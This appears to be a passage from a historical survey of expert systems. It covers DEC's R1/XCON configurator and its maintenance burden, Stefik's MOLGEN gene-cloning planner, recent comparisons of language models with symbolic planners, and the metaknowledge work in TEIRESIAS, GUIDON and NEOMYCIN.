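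DEC then tested R1 on the company's 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts examined the results, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour each on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes. Ten of these concerned finer details than human configurers normally worked out. The team corrected R1 after each batch of ten orders, so the program was still improving during the test.

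R1 did less well at first in regular use. Between May and December 1980, factory staff reported problems with about 40 per cent of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in entering the order, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in R1 or its database, so roughly a quarter of orders seem to have exposed a real fault. Many people at DEC had expected R1 to get at least 90 per cent of orders right by then.

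About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and R1 correctly added the missing parts. The factories also objected to this, because they wanted to start assembling what the customer had ordered while they asked whether to supply the rest. The team changed R1 to configure such orders twice, once with the additions and once without any component that depended on a missing part.

McDermott thought the project was lucky not to have started with DEC's older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components and less precise constraints. He believed that R1 would probably never have been adopted if it had. Bobrow and colleagues report that DEC almost cancelled the project three times, partly because the name "expert system" led people to expect an instant expert. McDermott contrasted finished programs, which have no bugs, with experts, who are not finished until they die, and he worried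 that even R1's supporters still expected it to stop making mistakes one day.

### How well it worked and what it saved

Later summaries credit XCON with about 2,500 rules, 80,000 orders processed by 1986, accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent and savings of $25 million a year. The rule count does not match the 1986 date. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, based on a 1983 conference talk by a DEC employee, gives 2,500, but Bobrow and colleagues put the total at about 3,500 in 1986.

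The accuracy figure is harder to assess. Bobrow and colleagues say that XCON configured over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders. This resembles the accuracy figure but measures the share of orders the system handled, not the share it got right. An accuracy rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. In the 1979 test, ignoring details that human configurers did not work out would have reduced the mistakes counted from 12 to two.

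*Putting Knowledge to Work*, a Time magazine article from the late 1980s, puts the savings at $25 million a year. The University of Auckland account says that DEC claimed savings of about $40 million a year and that the system had cost many millions to develop. These estimates depend on what DEC would have spent without XCON, which outsiders could not observe.

The savings were probably substantial, though their size is uncertain. Bobrow and colleagues explain that customers paid only once their machines were working, so an order with a missing part delayed DEC's income. XCON also configured similar orders in similar ways, which let the factory adapt its methods to them. The technical editors kept their jobs, handled more orders and could spend their time on the unusual ones. DEC later developed XSEL, which helped salespeople choose components and passed the order to XCON, and XSITE, which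 helped prepare the customer's site.

### The cost of upkeep

In 1980 McDermott named the ease of extending R1 as one of the project's two main lessons. The team added the double configuration of incomplete orders, and later the ability to follow a customer's special instructions, with virtually no change to the existing rules.

McDermott's history of the project a year later was more cautious. Adding rules one at a time had left some duplicates and some groups of rules that one general rule could replace. Rewriting R1 in OPS5 took four person-months and reduced the number of rules from about 750 to 500, although the new version could do more. He predicted that R1 would need rewriting again.

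By 1987 the system had become increasingly difficult to change, according to Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. The number of rules had risen sharply:

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
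| 1983–84 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway |

In 1989, when DEC's specialists looked back on a decade of work in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, XCON had 10,129 rules.

Bobrow and colleagues break down the rules that DEC had added by 1986. About half improved R1's performance at its existing job. Another 35 per cent covered new types of computer, and about 15 per cent extended the job to include tasks such as laying out cables. By then the work had taken more than 50 person-years.

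Existing rules also had to change as DEC changed its products. Soloway reports that about half the rules changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is about 60 a week.

Each change could affect rules that nobody had edited. If DEC introduced a new adaptor that needed a different regulator, and an engineer wrote a special rule for it, OPS would choose that rule in cases where it had previously chosen the general power-supply rule, even though the general rule had not changed. An engineer therefore could not tell when a rule would fire just by reading it, and had to consider every other rule that might match at the same time. McDermott's task markers limited this problem by dividing the rules into groups, which contained about eight rules each in 1980. But the markers were only names, and R1 had no description of what each task was for, so engineers had to work that out from the rules.

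DEC set up a group of 12 for this work in 1980. Those who maintained the program took about three months to become proficient in OPS5. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later created a training programme for maintainers, with 14 weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

To make the rules easier to change, DEC developed a new rule language called RIME and began writing XCON's successor in it. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. The developers therefore divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize in part of the product range. This made it easier to find the relevant rules, but it could not slow the changes to the products themselves.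 DEC appears to have retired XCON in the early 1990s.

### Configurators and rule engines after R1

Wright and colleagues had a similar problem at the telephone company AT&T, where the knowledge about some products changed almost as fast as DEC's. Their configurator, PROSE, described the products instead of the steps for putting them together. One type of equipment shelf, for example, has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack must share. PROSE stored the constraint that the number of packs of one kind cannot exceed seven minus the number of the other.

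PROSE could use the same limit to build a configuration or to check one that a customer had drawn up. The software also detected many contradictions when engineers added new product information. Its developers, Wright and colleagues, judged the descriptions easy for product experts to read and correct. PROSE still used rules, applying some of its limits by simple forward chaining.

*A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces the field from rule-based systems such as R1, through configurators based on product models, to toolkits for mass customization. These toolkits let customers tailor a product to their own needs, so buyers now do part of the technical editor's work.

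R1's way of applying rules has also lasted. OPS5 used Charles Forgy's Rete algorithm, which stores partial matches between rules and working memory and updates them when working memory changes, instead of rechecking every rule. McDermott reported that the time per cycle was almost independent of the number of rules. Many later rule engines, the general programs that businesses use to apply rules about matters such as prices or eligibility, use Rete or a variant of it.

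## MOLGEN: planning genetics experiments

MOLGEN was a Stanford program of the late 1970s that planned experiments in molecular genetics. It had to build a different plan for each experiment because no fixed sequence of steps suits them all, whereas R1 could work through the same six subtasks for every computer order.

### What planning adds to diagnosis

A planning program has to predict the state of the world after each step, because the steps change it. A diagnostic program's questions, by contrast, do not change the patient's disease. Goals that are easy to achieve separately can also interfere with each other. For example, a driver with a flat battery needs jump cables and a second car, but if a neighbour takes the only other car to buy the cables, there is no second battery to connect until the neighbour comes back.

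Half-finished plans, like R1's half-filled cabinets, are also hard to judge. A driver who has jumper cables but no second car may need only one phone call to get the car started, or may be no closer to starting it than before.

One remedy is to outline the whole plan before filling in the details. ABSTRIPS, which planned how a robot should move boxes between rooms, did this by ranking the conditions that each action required. An object's type and colour ranked 4, because the robot could not change them. The room an object was in ranked 3, whether a device was plugged in ranked 2, and whether two things were next to each other ranked 1. The program first made a plan that considered only the top-ranked conditions, then revised it to meet the conditions at each lower rank in turn. An early version might settle the robot's route through the rooms, and a later one would add opening the doors.

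*Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) presents ABSTRIPS as a modification of STRIPS, an earlier planner that considered every detail. ABSTRIPS was much more efficient, and its advantage grew with plan length. However, it had to use the same ranking of details for every problem. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* later showed that the method also assumes the details do not affect one another and can slow a planner down when they do.

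Sacerdoti's next planner, NOAH, looks for steps that interfere with each other. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) points out that people usually carry out a plan one step at a time, but a planner need not order the steps from the start. Stefik and colleagues illustrate this with two goals, painting a ceiling and painting a ladder. NOAH expands the ceiling job into getting paint, getting the ladder and applying the paint. It expands the ladder job into getting paint and applying it, and leaves the order of the two jobs open. It then finds that painting the ladder would make the ladder unusable for the ceiling job, so it puts the ceiling first. Later it can combine the two trips for paint. A program that arbitrarily put the ladder first would have to plan around a wet ladder.

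Like NOAH, MOLGEN put off decisions until there was a reason to make them. NOAH put off ordering the steps, while MOLGEN mainly put off choosing materials.

### Constraints

*Planning with Constraints* (Stefik, 1981) describes how MOLGEN uses constraints to keep track of the connections between different parts of a plan. A constraint is a relation that must hold between objects in the plan, for example that a bacterium and a piece of DNA are compatible. The program can record a constraint before choosing either object. The constraint then rules out some choices and partially describes the objects still to be chosen.

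MOLGEN formulated, propagated and satisfied constraints. It formulated new ones as it added detail to the plan, whereas DENDRAL's structure generator worked from a list supplied at the start. It propagated constraints by working out what a requirement in one part of the plan implied for another. It satisfied them by searching its knowledge base for available objects that met all the requirements so far. If it found none, it could make building one a new goal.

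The knowledge base described 74 kinds of laboratory object and 13 specific operations. Each operation belonged to one of four general types: merging things, increasing the amount of something, changing its properties, and sorting a mixture into its parts. MOLGEN outlined a plan using the general types, then replaced them with specific operations.

### The rat-insulin experiment

Geneticists clone a gene by inserting it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and may produce the protein it codes for. A plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can absorb, usually carries the gene. In 1977, a team that included Axel Ullrich reported cloning the rat insulin gene, and Stefik gave MOLGEN the same goal. The program had to plan how to obtain a culture of bacteria containing the gene in a carrier such as a plasmid. The goal did not specify which bacterium or carrier to use.

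MOLGEN began by comparing this goal with its description of an ordinary bacterium, which lacked the plasmid with the extra gene. To remove this difference, the program proposed two merges, one to join the insulin gene to a plasmid and another to put that plasmid into a bacterium.

MOLGEN then refined the second merge into transformation, the operation in which bacteria absorb plasmids. Transformation works only if the bacterium and plasmid are compatible. MOLGEN recorded this requirement as a constraint and left both choices open, because a later step might have ruled out a pair chosen this early.

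Next it simulated the transformation. Some bacteria never absorb a plasmid, so the predicted result was a mixture, while the goal called for bacteria that all carried the gene. To remove this difference, MOLGEN proposed a sorting step. The only suitable operation it had was screening, which uses an antibiotic to kill the unwanted bacteria. The antibiotic became another object to choose, with two constraints. Bacteria with the plasmid had to be resistant to the antibiotic, and bacteria without the plasmid had to be vulnerable to it.

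MOLGEN then propagated these two constraints backward through the plan. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The two groups of bacteria are of the same type, so they have the same chromosome. A resistance gene on the chromosome would protect both groups.
2. The only difference between the groups is the plasmid, so the loaded plasmid must carry the resistance gene.
3. The loaded plasmid consists of the original plasmid and the insulin gene. The insulin gene gives no resistance, so the original plasmid must already carry the resistance gene.

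MOLGEN could now use a requirement from the screening step, near the end of the experiment, to choose the plasmid at the beginning. This let it reject unsuitable plasmids without first building a complete plan around each one.

Merging the gene with the plasmid added further constraints. To join two pieces of DNA, a geneticist gives them matching "sticky ends" by cutting them with a restriction enzyme, which cuts DNA only at particular sites. The enzyme had to cut the plasmid without cutting the resistance gene or the insulin gene. MOLGEN also added a linker, a short piece of DNA that acts as an adaptor between the insulin gene and the plasmid. The linker needed a site for the same enzyme.

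The knowledge base offered 3 bacteria, 4 plasmids, 9 antibiotics, 32 enzymes and 1 linker, which makes 3,456 combinations. MOLGEN formulated 12 constraints in all. The main reductions were these:

| Constraint added | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| None | 3,456 |
| The bacterium and plasmid are compatible | 1,152 |
| The plasmid carries resistance to the antibiotic | 160 |
| The plasmid has a site for the enzyme | 21 |
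| The enzyme does not cut the resistance gene | 10 |
| The linker has a site for the enzyme | 4 |

MOLGEN never had to keep track of more than 21 combinations at once, because it ignored choices such as the enzyme until the plan needed them. Compatibility left *E. coli* as the only possible bacterium. The linker constraint reduced the possible enzymes from six to one, HindIII. Although the constraint did not involve plasmids directly, it also eliminated the plasmid ColE1, because every remaining combination with ColE1 used an enzyme other than HindIII.

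All four surviving plans used *E. coli*, HindIII and the same linker. Two used the plasmid pBR322, one with tetracycline as the antibiotic and the other with ampicillin. The remaining two used tetracycline, one with the plasmid pSC101 and the other with pMB9. The pMB9 plan was the one Ullrich's team had published.

The fall from 3,456 to four is less impressive than it seems. Stefik acknowledges that the answer depended partly on the knowledge base having only one linker, and that a full stock would have left more solutions. MOLGEN also had no information about promoters, the stretches of DNA that control whether a gene is active. With that knowledge, it would have formulated more constraints, and some of the four plans might have failed them.

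### Least commitment, guessing and undoing

Least commitment is the policy of making a decision only when the constraints justify it. A companion paper, *Planning and Meta-Planning* (Stefik, 1981), explains how MOLGEN followed it. When the program lacked the information to finish a piece of planning, it suspended that piece, worked on another part of the plan and came back later.

While planning one cloning experiment, MOLGEN formulated the constraint that the enzyme must not cut the insulin gene. The plan had no cutting step yet, so the program had nowhere to propagate the constraint. It suspended the propagation and resumed it when another part of the planning added a cutting step.

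As long as MOLGEN could continue in this way and its knowledge was correct, it never had to take back a decision. A bug gave Stefik some evidence that the order of work affected efficiency more than correctness. When several pieces of planning were ready at once, MOLGEN was supposed to look for differences first, then add steps, and refine them last. The bug reversed these priorities. The faulty version still seemed to make correct decisions, but it kept starting, suspending and resuming jobs, and it never completed a plan.

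Least commitment fails when several choices remain and no constraint favours any of them. For example, two antibiotics might both work, but the program cannot develop the rest of the plan until it picks one, and no further information will arrive to guide the choice. Stefik and colleagues call this a least-commitment deadlock.

When MOLGEN reached a deadlock, it guessed by estimating how useful the best option for each suspended planning step would be and going ahead with the highest-rated one. After a single guess, it returned to least commitment, because the guess might have produced enough new constraints to continue.

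When a bad guess left a later part of the plan with no possible solution, MOLGEN looked for a guess that had fed directly into the blocked part and removed its effects. Undoing guesses was the weakest part of the program, because it could not trace all the consequences of a guess or check that undoing it had solved the problem. If MOLGEN found no guess to undo, it printed an apology and stopped.

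Researchers disagreed about how much guessing a planner should do. HACKER, an earlier program by Gerald Sussman, made a quick plan using simple assumptions and then repaired it. Sacerdoti thought that HACKER made mistakes because it decided too early, and that it wasted a lot of work. Ira Goldstein replied that many such bugs were "manifestations of creative thinking" and a normal part of solving a hard problem. Stefik's compromise was to guess only when necessary. He thought the amount a program guessed was a measure of how much knowledge it lacked.

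The best policy also depends on how common good plans are. If almost any plan would work, guessing takes less effort than careful bookkeeping. Stefik chose the cautious policy because an experiment assembled at random is unlikely to work.

### Planning about planning

MOLGEN separated its knowledge into three layers, each of which controlled the one below it.

| Layer | What its operations act on | Examples |
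|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Bacteria, plasmids, enzymes and other materials | Join two pieces of DNA, screen with an antibiotic |
| Design | The plan for the experiment | Propose a laboratory step, predict its result, propagate a constraint |
| Strategy | The work of designing the plan | Look for new design work, resume suspended work, guess, undo |

The laboratory layer described what a technician could do but not when to do it. The design layer chose and arranged laboratory steps, which is planning in the ordinary sense. The strategy layer chose and arranged design steps in the same way, which Stefik called meta-planning, or planning about planning. A very simple program above all three layers switched between least commitment and guessing.

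Stefik explains the distinction with the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river without letting the missionaries come to harm. Rowing two people across is a step in the plan, while deciding to try a sequence of crossings, or to describe the problem differently, is a step in finding the plan.

The layers were meant to keep decisions about planning manageable. Many programs of the time kept all pending tasks on one list, each with a priority. Setting a task's priority might require considering every other task, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks. If the list mixes decisions about genetics with decisions about planning, such as whether to guess yet, a change to one kind can disrupt the other. In MOLGEN, a strategy operation could check, without using any information about genetics, whether a suspended design step was ready to resume.

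Stefik credited the idea to Randall Davis's metarules for MYCIN. He did not claim that his set of operations would suit every field, and he tested it only on genetics.

### What MOLGEN never did

MOLGEN planned only a few experiments, all in gene cloning. It failed to solve some others satisfactorily, and it could not represent some laboratory techniques even within gene cloning. Stefik, who had built the program to test ideas about planning, said it would be misleading to call it a useful aid for geneticists.

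The rat-insulin case shows that MOLGEN could reconstruct a design that scientists had already carried out, which is weaker evidence than a successful new experiment would be. MOLGEN simulated its laboratory steps, and Stefik reports no laboratory trial of the three plans that differed from the published one. The program could not follow an experiment in progress and change the plan if something went wrong, nor could it design an experiment to test a theory.

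MOLGEN's constraints also described only materials, not the plan as a whole, so a user could not ask for an experiment with at most 12 steps. The program propagated constraints by matching their exact written form, so it could miss the same requirement in different words. It represented time only by giving a bacterium a new name after each change, which made it hard to reason about how long a condition would last.

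If MOLGEN lacked the knowledge to formulate a constraint, it could propose an experiment that would not work. If it lacked the knowledge to propagate one, it might still find a good plan, but the extra searching could take so long that in practice it might never finish. Genetics was changing quickly, and Stefik saw the difficulty of getting current knowledge into the computer as a serious obstacle to practical use.

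Another MOLGEN planner, by Peter Friedland, devised less of each plan from scratch. It started with an outline of a type of experiment that had worked before and chose a suitable laboratory method for each step, as geneticists often do.

### From spacecraft to language models

Later planners handled time and unexpected events better. In May 1999, NASA tested its Remote Agent software aboard the spacecraft Deep Space 1. The software planned and carried out the spacecraft's activities, working out how long they would take and which could overlap. When engineers simulated faults, it could make a new plan.

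Many planners now read problems in PDDL, a formal language from 1998. A PDDL description lists the available actions, with what each one requires and what it changes. People usually had to write these descriptions by hand. Language models can help avoid that work, either by making the plan themselves or by sharing the job with a symbolic program.

The best models can now do a great deal of planning alone. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compares them with LAMA and other symbolic planners on problems from a 2023 planning competition. It also includes versions in which meaningless symbols replace all the names, so that a model cannot rely on familiar words. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better, partly because it often recognised a well-known puzzle from its structure. On the four types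 of problem it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer disguised problems than ordinary ones. It needed much more reasoning for the disguised problems and sometimes reached its output limit.

Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, but a long plan is not necessarily hard to find. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that a robot carrying balls between rooms can repeat one simple pattern many times. A much shorter plan for stacking blocks may be harder to find because its goals interfere, as they do in NOAH's ladder example.

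How much a symbolic planner adds depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested language models on PlanBench, a set of planning problems, alone and as part of a system that uses PDDL. The system raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 also improved substantially, reaching 100 per cent on three of the four problem types. Gemini 3 Flash, which had almost no room to improve, averaged about 97 per cent with or without the system.

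In another approach, the model proposes the plan and a symbolic program checks it. One such program, VAL, goes through the plan step by step. If the plan fails, VAL reports the first faulty step and the conditions that did not hold, which gives the model a specific fault to repair. *EvoPlan* (2026) combined VAL with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on block-stacking problems. Together they solved every problem with ordinary or gibberish names, and 76.7 per cent of those with misleading English words as names. GPT-4o, planning alone, solved 34 per cent of the problems with ordinary names and none of the others. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the checker, because GPT-4o is an older and different model.

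VAL can only check a plan against the description it receives. If that description left out a fact about promoters, as MOLGEN's knowledge base did, VAL would approve a cloning experiment that could fail in the laboratory. According to *TESS* (2026), most systems that combine language models with classical planners also still work mainly on small problems and struggle when there are many objects to track.

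## TEIRESIAS and NEOMYCIN: giving MYCIN knowledge about its own knowledge

In the mid-1970s Randall Davis, at Stanford, was working on three problems with MYCIN. The rule editor that experts used lacked information about how the rules were built. The program that answered users' questions needed similar information, and MYCIN had no good way to choose which rules to try first. *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, recounts that Davis saw metaknowledge as the common answer. He put it into TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN named after the blind seer in *Oedipus the King*.

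William Clancey, another member of the group, tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and found that the rules left out much of what students needed. He then helped rebuild MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stored its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical facts.

### Four forms of metaknowledge

Davis and Buchanan explain in *Meta-Level Knowledge* that metaknowledge lets a program use the same rules in several ways. MYCIN runs its rules to reach a conclusion, while TEIRESIAS can also read them as data and compare them with one another.

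Davis and Buchanan separate metaknowledge about how a system represents things from metaknowledge about the field. In the car program, every rule has conditions followed by a conclusion. This concerns representation, and would also be true of rules about washing machines. The rules about flat batteries mention the lights, which concerns cars. Davis and Buchanan also separate metaknowledge that people supply from metaknowledge that the program derives. A mechanic could point out the pattern in the battery rules, or the program could find it by counting.

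TEIRESIAS used four forms:

| Form | What it contains | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule model | What the rules on one topic have in common | The field | The program |
| Schema | How the system stores one kind of item | Representation | People |
| Function template | The order of the parts in one kind of condition | Representation | People |
| Metarule | Which rules to skip or try first | The field | People |

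Davis and Buchanan illustrate most of these with an imaginary investment adviser. Its rule model for choosing an area of investment covers six rules. It records that most of them mention the rate of return and the time scale, and that certain other attributes tend to appear together. TEIRESIAS builds such models by simple counting and rebuilds the relevant ones whenever an expert changes a rule.

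TEIRESIAS uses schemas to ask an expert for the details of something new, so the expert doesn't need to know how the system stores them. Suppose an expert's rule recommends shares in Georgia-Pacific, a company missing from the knowledge base. TEIRESIAS finds the schema for stock names and asks which markets trade the shares, since when, and what their risk class is. If the expert enters AMEX, the name of a stock exchange, as the risk class, TEIRESIAS rejects the answer because no such class exists. The schema also shows which other data a new stock affects, so TEIRESIAS asks which of four lists of shares to add it to.

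Function templates let TEIRESIAS build and take apart the conditions in rules. The template for SAME, a function that tests whether an object's attribute has a particular value, is "object, attribute, value". To encode the condition that a client's tax bracket is 50 per cent, TEIRESIAS fills the three places with the client, the tax bracket and 50 per cent. It can also look in the second place of an existing condition to find its attribute. It needs this ability to do the counting for its rule models.

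For pelvic abscesses, one of MYCIN's metarules puts rules that mention the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, ahead of rules that mention Gram-positive rods.

### Adding an investment rule

TEIRESIAS collects new rules while an expert corrects a mistake. In the investment example, the expert has run the adviser for a client with moderate investment experience and disagrees with the result. The knowledge base lacks a rule for suggesting high-technology shares, so the expert types one in. The rule applies if the client's income-tax bracket is 50 per cent and the client is following market trends carefully, and it has a certainty factor of 0.8.

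TEIRESIAS looks for keywords in each line, works out several possible meanings and favours those that fit the rule model. On its first attempt, it turns the condition about market trends into two wrong conditions, that the market has risen recently and that the client manages his assets carefully. The expert can correct these in a rule editor.

TEIRESIAS then compares the corrected rule with the rule model. Most rules that mention both the tax bracket and how closely the client follows the market also mention the client's investment experience. The new rule does not, so TEIRESIAS offers to write the missing condition. The expert agrees, and TEIRESIAS proposes the condition "the amount of investment experience of the client is moderate".

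TEIRESIAS takes the word "moderate" from the client's case because the new rule has to fire for this client to correct the mistake. But a sensible rule might also cover clients with more experience, so the proposal is only a reasonable guess, and the expert can reject it.

Davis and Buchanan made this example by replacing the medical terms in a real session with MYCIN; there was no investment program. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces the original session, in which MYCIN had wrongly named *Pseudomonas* and missed two other bacteria. TEIRESIAS traced the first error with the expert's help. One rule had concluded *Pseudomonas* partly because MYCIN had not established which broader group the organism belonged to, and no rule in the knowledge base could have established the group for this patient. The expert supplied such a rule, and TEIRESIAS suggested adding a condition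 about where the organism had entered the body. When MYCIN ran the case again, all three errors were gone.

Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule from a working knowledge base. The session therefore shows that TEIRESIAS could help an expert replace one missing rule, which is much easier than building a new knowledge base. Davis thought the method best suited to the later stages of construction, when most of the rules are already in place.

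The rule models could also mislead an expert, because they rested on the assumption that the existing rules were correct and that new ones would resemble them. Some models came from as few as two rules, so a coincidence could look like a pattern. Davis acknowledged that TEIRESIAS might then "continue stubbornly down the wrong path".

An expert could also ask TEIRESIAS where it needed more knowledge. It would start with the topics that had the weakest rule models, and might report that only two rules could identify enterococcus. This was a crude guide to what was missing, because TEIRESIAS had no information about how much there was to know about each organism. It could not determine whether two rules covered everything known about one or a hundred were too few.

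### How a metarule changes the search

Without metarules, MYCIN tries every rule that could establish its current goal, in a fixed order. With metarules, it takes an extra step:

1. It collects the rules that could establish the current goal.
2. It looks for metarules attached to that goal and runs them.
3. It removes or reorders rules according to their conclusions.
4. It tries the rules that remain.

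Suppose ten rules could identify an organism, and four of them depend on comparing it with organisms from earlier cultures. For certain cultures, one of MYCIN's metarules marks those four as useless, so MYCIN tries only the other six and skips any questions needed only for the four. The skipped rules may still be correct, but they would probably have failed in this case, and checking them would have taken time.

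The pelvic-abscess metarule saves much less, because all ten rules stay on the list. MYCIN normally tries every relevant rule, so the new order mainly changes the sequence of questions. Computing time was a minor concern in either case. *Additional Knowledge Structures* estimates that MYCIN ran about 50 rules a second and between 1 and 25 rules from one question to the next, so the doctor waited half a second at most. The extra questions raised by a useless rule took more of the doctor's time.

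Metarules refer to other rules by their content. The metarule in the example applies to any rule that mentions an earlier organism, including rules that an expert adds later. If it listed the rules by number instead, the list would need checking after every change to the rules.

Programmers can also control the order of rules by giving them numerical priorities, but Davis and Buchanan point out two drawbacks. If one group has priority 6 and another has priority 5, a reader cannot tell why from the numbers. If somebody later lowers the first group to 4 for an unrelated reason, the intended order reverses. A metarule states the order directly. Because it has the same format as an ordinary rule, MYCIN's explanation facility can also display it when a user asks how the program chose what to do.

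In practice MYCIN hardly used metarules. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that the program's cautious policy of trying every rule left few opportunities to use them. Only one or two metarules made good medical sense, and the builders could have had the same effect by reordering the rules or their conditions by hand. Checking for metarules at every goal also took time, which was wasted if MYCIN was going to try all the rules anyway.

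The policy of trying everything depended on having time for all of MYCIN's questions, usually between 20 and 70, but in an emergency a doctor cannot stop to gather a full history. Davis and Buchanan also expected knowledge bases to grow until exhaustive search became impractical. MYCIN had too few metarules to test how well they would work at that size.

### Teaching from MYCIN's rules

In 1975 Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he thought the label should have read "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". His tutoring program GUIDON tested whether students could learn from those representations.

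Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes a lesson in which the student played the consultant, asking for information about a patient and suggesting which organisms might be responsible. MYCIN had already solved the case using its knowledge base of about 450 rules. GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's and used a separate set of teaching rules to decide when to give a hint or ask a question.

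In one lesson, the student asked why the patient's serious burns mattered, and GUIDON cited the rule linking burns to *Pseudomonas*. When the student then asked for help, GUIDON suggested finding out whether the infection was bacterial, fungal, viral or tuberculous, because that condition of the rule was still undecided. Clancey had found that the rules were not enough by themselves, so he had also given GUIDON notes on the reasons for some rules and descriptions of patterns among them.

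GUIDON could therefore conduct a lesson, but it could not teach students to reason as a doctor does. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey recalls his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student. A WHY answer showed which rule needed a fact and which goal the rule served. The student also needed to know why the rule was true and why a doctor would think of it at that point.

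The order of MYCIN's questions was a particular problem. In one meningitis case, it asked about surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, ear infections, removal of the spleen and burns. Each question came from a different rule or group of rules, and MYCIN tried the rules in the order in which people had entered them. A student who copied this sequence would not have learned how to approach a case.

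### What rule 543 leaves out

Clancey's main example is a rule about patients who take steroids. In short form, it runs:

> If the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas* (0.1).

Only the last condition concerns steroids. The others set the context and also appear in about 40 similar rules. Clancey identifies three kinds of knowledge that the rule's author used but did not write down, which he calls strategic, structural and support knowledge.

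Strategic knowledge concerns the order of work. MYCIN checks the rule's four conditions from first to last, so it determines whether the patient has meningitis, then whether the infection is bacterial, and only then asks about steroids. This order moves the program from broad categories to narrow ones, as a doctor might. The rule would support the same conclusion with its conditions in any order, but if the steroid condition came first, MYCIN could ask about steroids before it had established that there was an infection. MYCIN has no record of why the conditions are in this order, so it cannot explain the order to a student.

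Other rules also use conditions to control which questions MYCIN asks. The rule about alcoholism first requires the patient to be over 17, which keeps MYCIN from asking about a child's drinking. Age is not part of the medical argument, but the condition looks exactly like the ones that are.

Structural knowledge concerns how categories fit together. Meningitis is a kind of infection, and bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis with common and unusual causes. MYCIN's knowledge base had no direct statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Patients also fall into categories. Steroids or a low white cell count can make someone a "compromised host", a patient with weak defences against infection. A student who knows this category can see what several rules have in common, but MYCIN handled the rules separately.

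Support knowledge is the reason the rule holds. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Without this reason, a student has to memorize the link between steroids and three organisms, and cannot work out when it might not apply.

MYCIN has a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently discolour the teeth, but the rule does not include this reason. A doctor who knows it may break the rule if an infection threatens the child's life, because stained teeth are the lesser harm.

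It is also hard to decide how much of the reason to record. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, points out that a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. Doctors often could not justify rules they followed every day, or took so long to find a reason that they were clearly not recalling steps they had used.

Clancey's solution was to explain rules at a middle level of detail. He wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed the explanation that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know how the organisms get from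 the lungs to the membranes around the brain. The program showed that short explanations were possible, but Clancey gives no results from students who used them.

### General metarules in NEOMYCIN

Clancey thought that Davis's metarules, like MYCIN's medical rules, left their underlying principles unstated. The pelvic-abscess metarule puts one group of bacteria before another because the first is a more common cause of pelvic infections, but it does not state the general principle of considering common causes first. A knowledge engineer continuing this way would need a separate metarule for each kind of infection, and students would have to work out the principle from the examples.

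In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger describe a system that separates general strategy from medical knowledge. Its metarules refer to categories such as common causes, unusual causes and subtypes, without naming any diseases or bacteria. A separate part of the knowledge base records which diseases and organisms belong in each category.

When NEOMYCIN is considering bacterial meningitis, two successive metarules direct it to pursue the common causes and then the unusual ones. It looks up the unusual causes and finds three, including Gram-negative rods and *Listeria*. It adds these to its current hypotheses and examines them in turn. A low white cell count would be relevant to the Gram-negative rods, but NEOMYCIN first asks more broadly whether the patient is a compromised host. A doctor would often do the same, because a "no" can make several narrower questions unnecessary.

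The same metarules would work for another disease with different entries under "unusual causes", but would not apply to a disease with no such entries. Other metarules help when the current hypotheses belong to different branches of medicine, such as an infection and a cancer. NEOMYCIN then looks for a feature that distinguishes them, perhaps how quickly the illness develops, and asks about it.

Clancey and Letsinger also added diseases that compete with meningitis. MYCIN could advise a doctor who already suspected an infection, but a student needs to learn when to suspect one. NEOMYCIN reasoned forward from findings to possible diseases, as experienced doctors often do, and used its current hypotheses to choose further questions.

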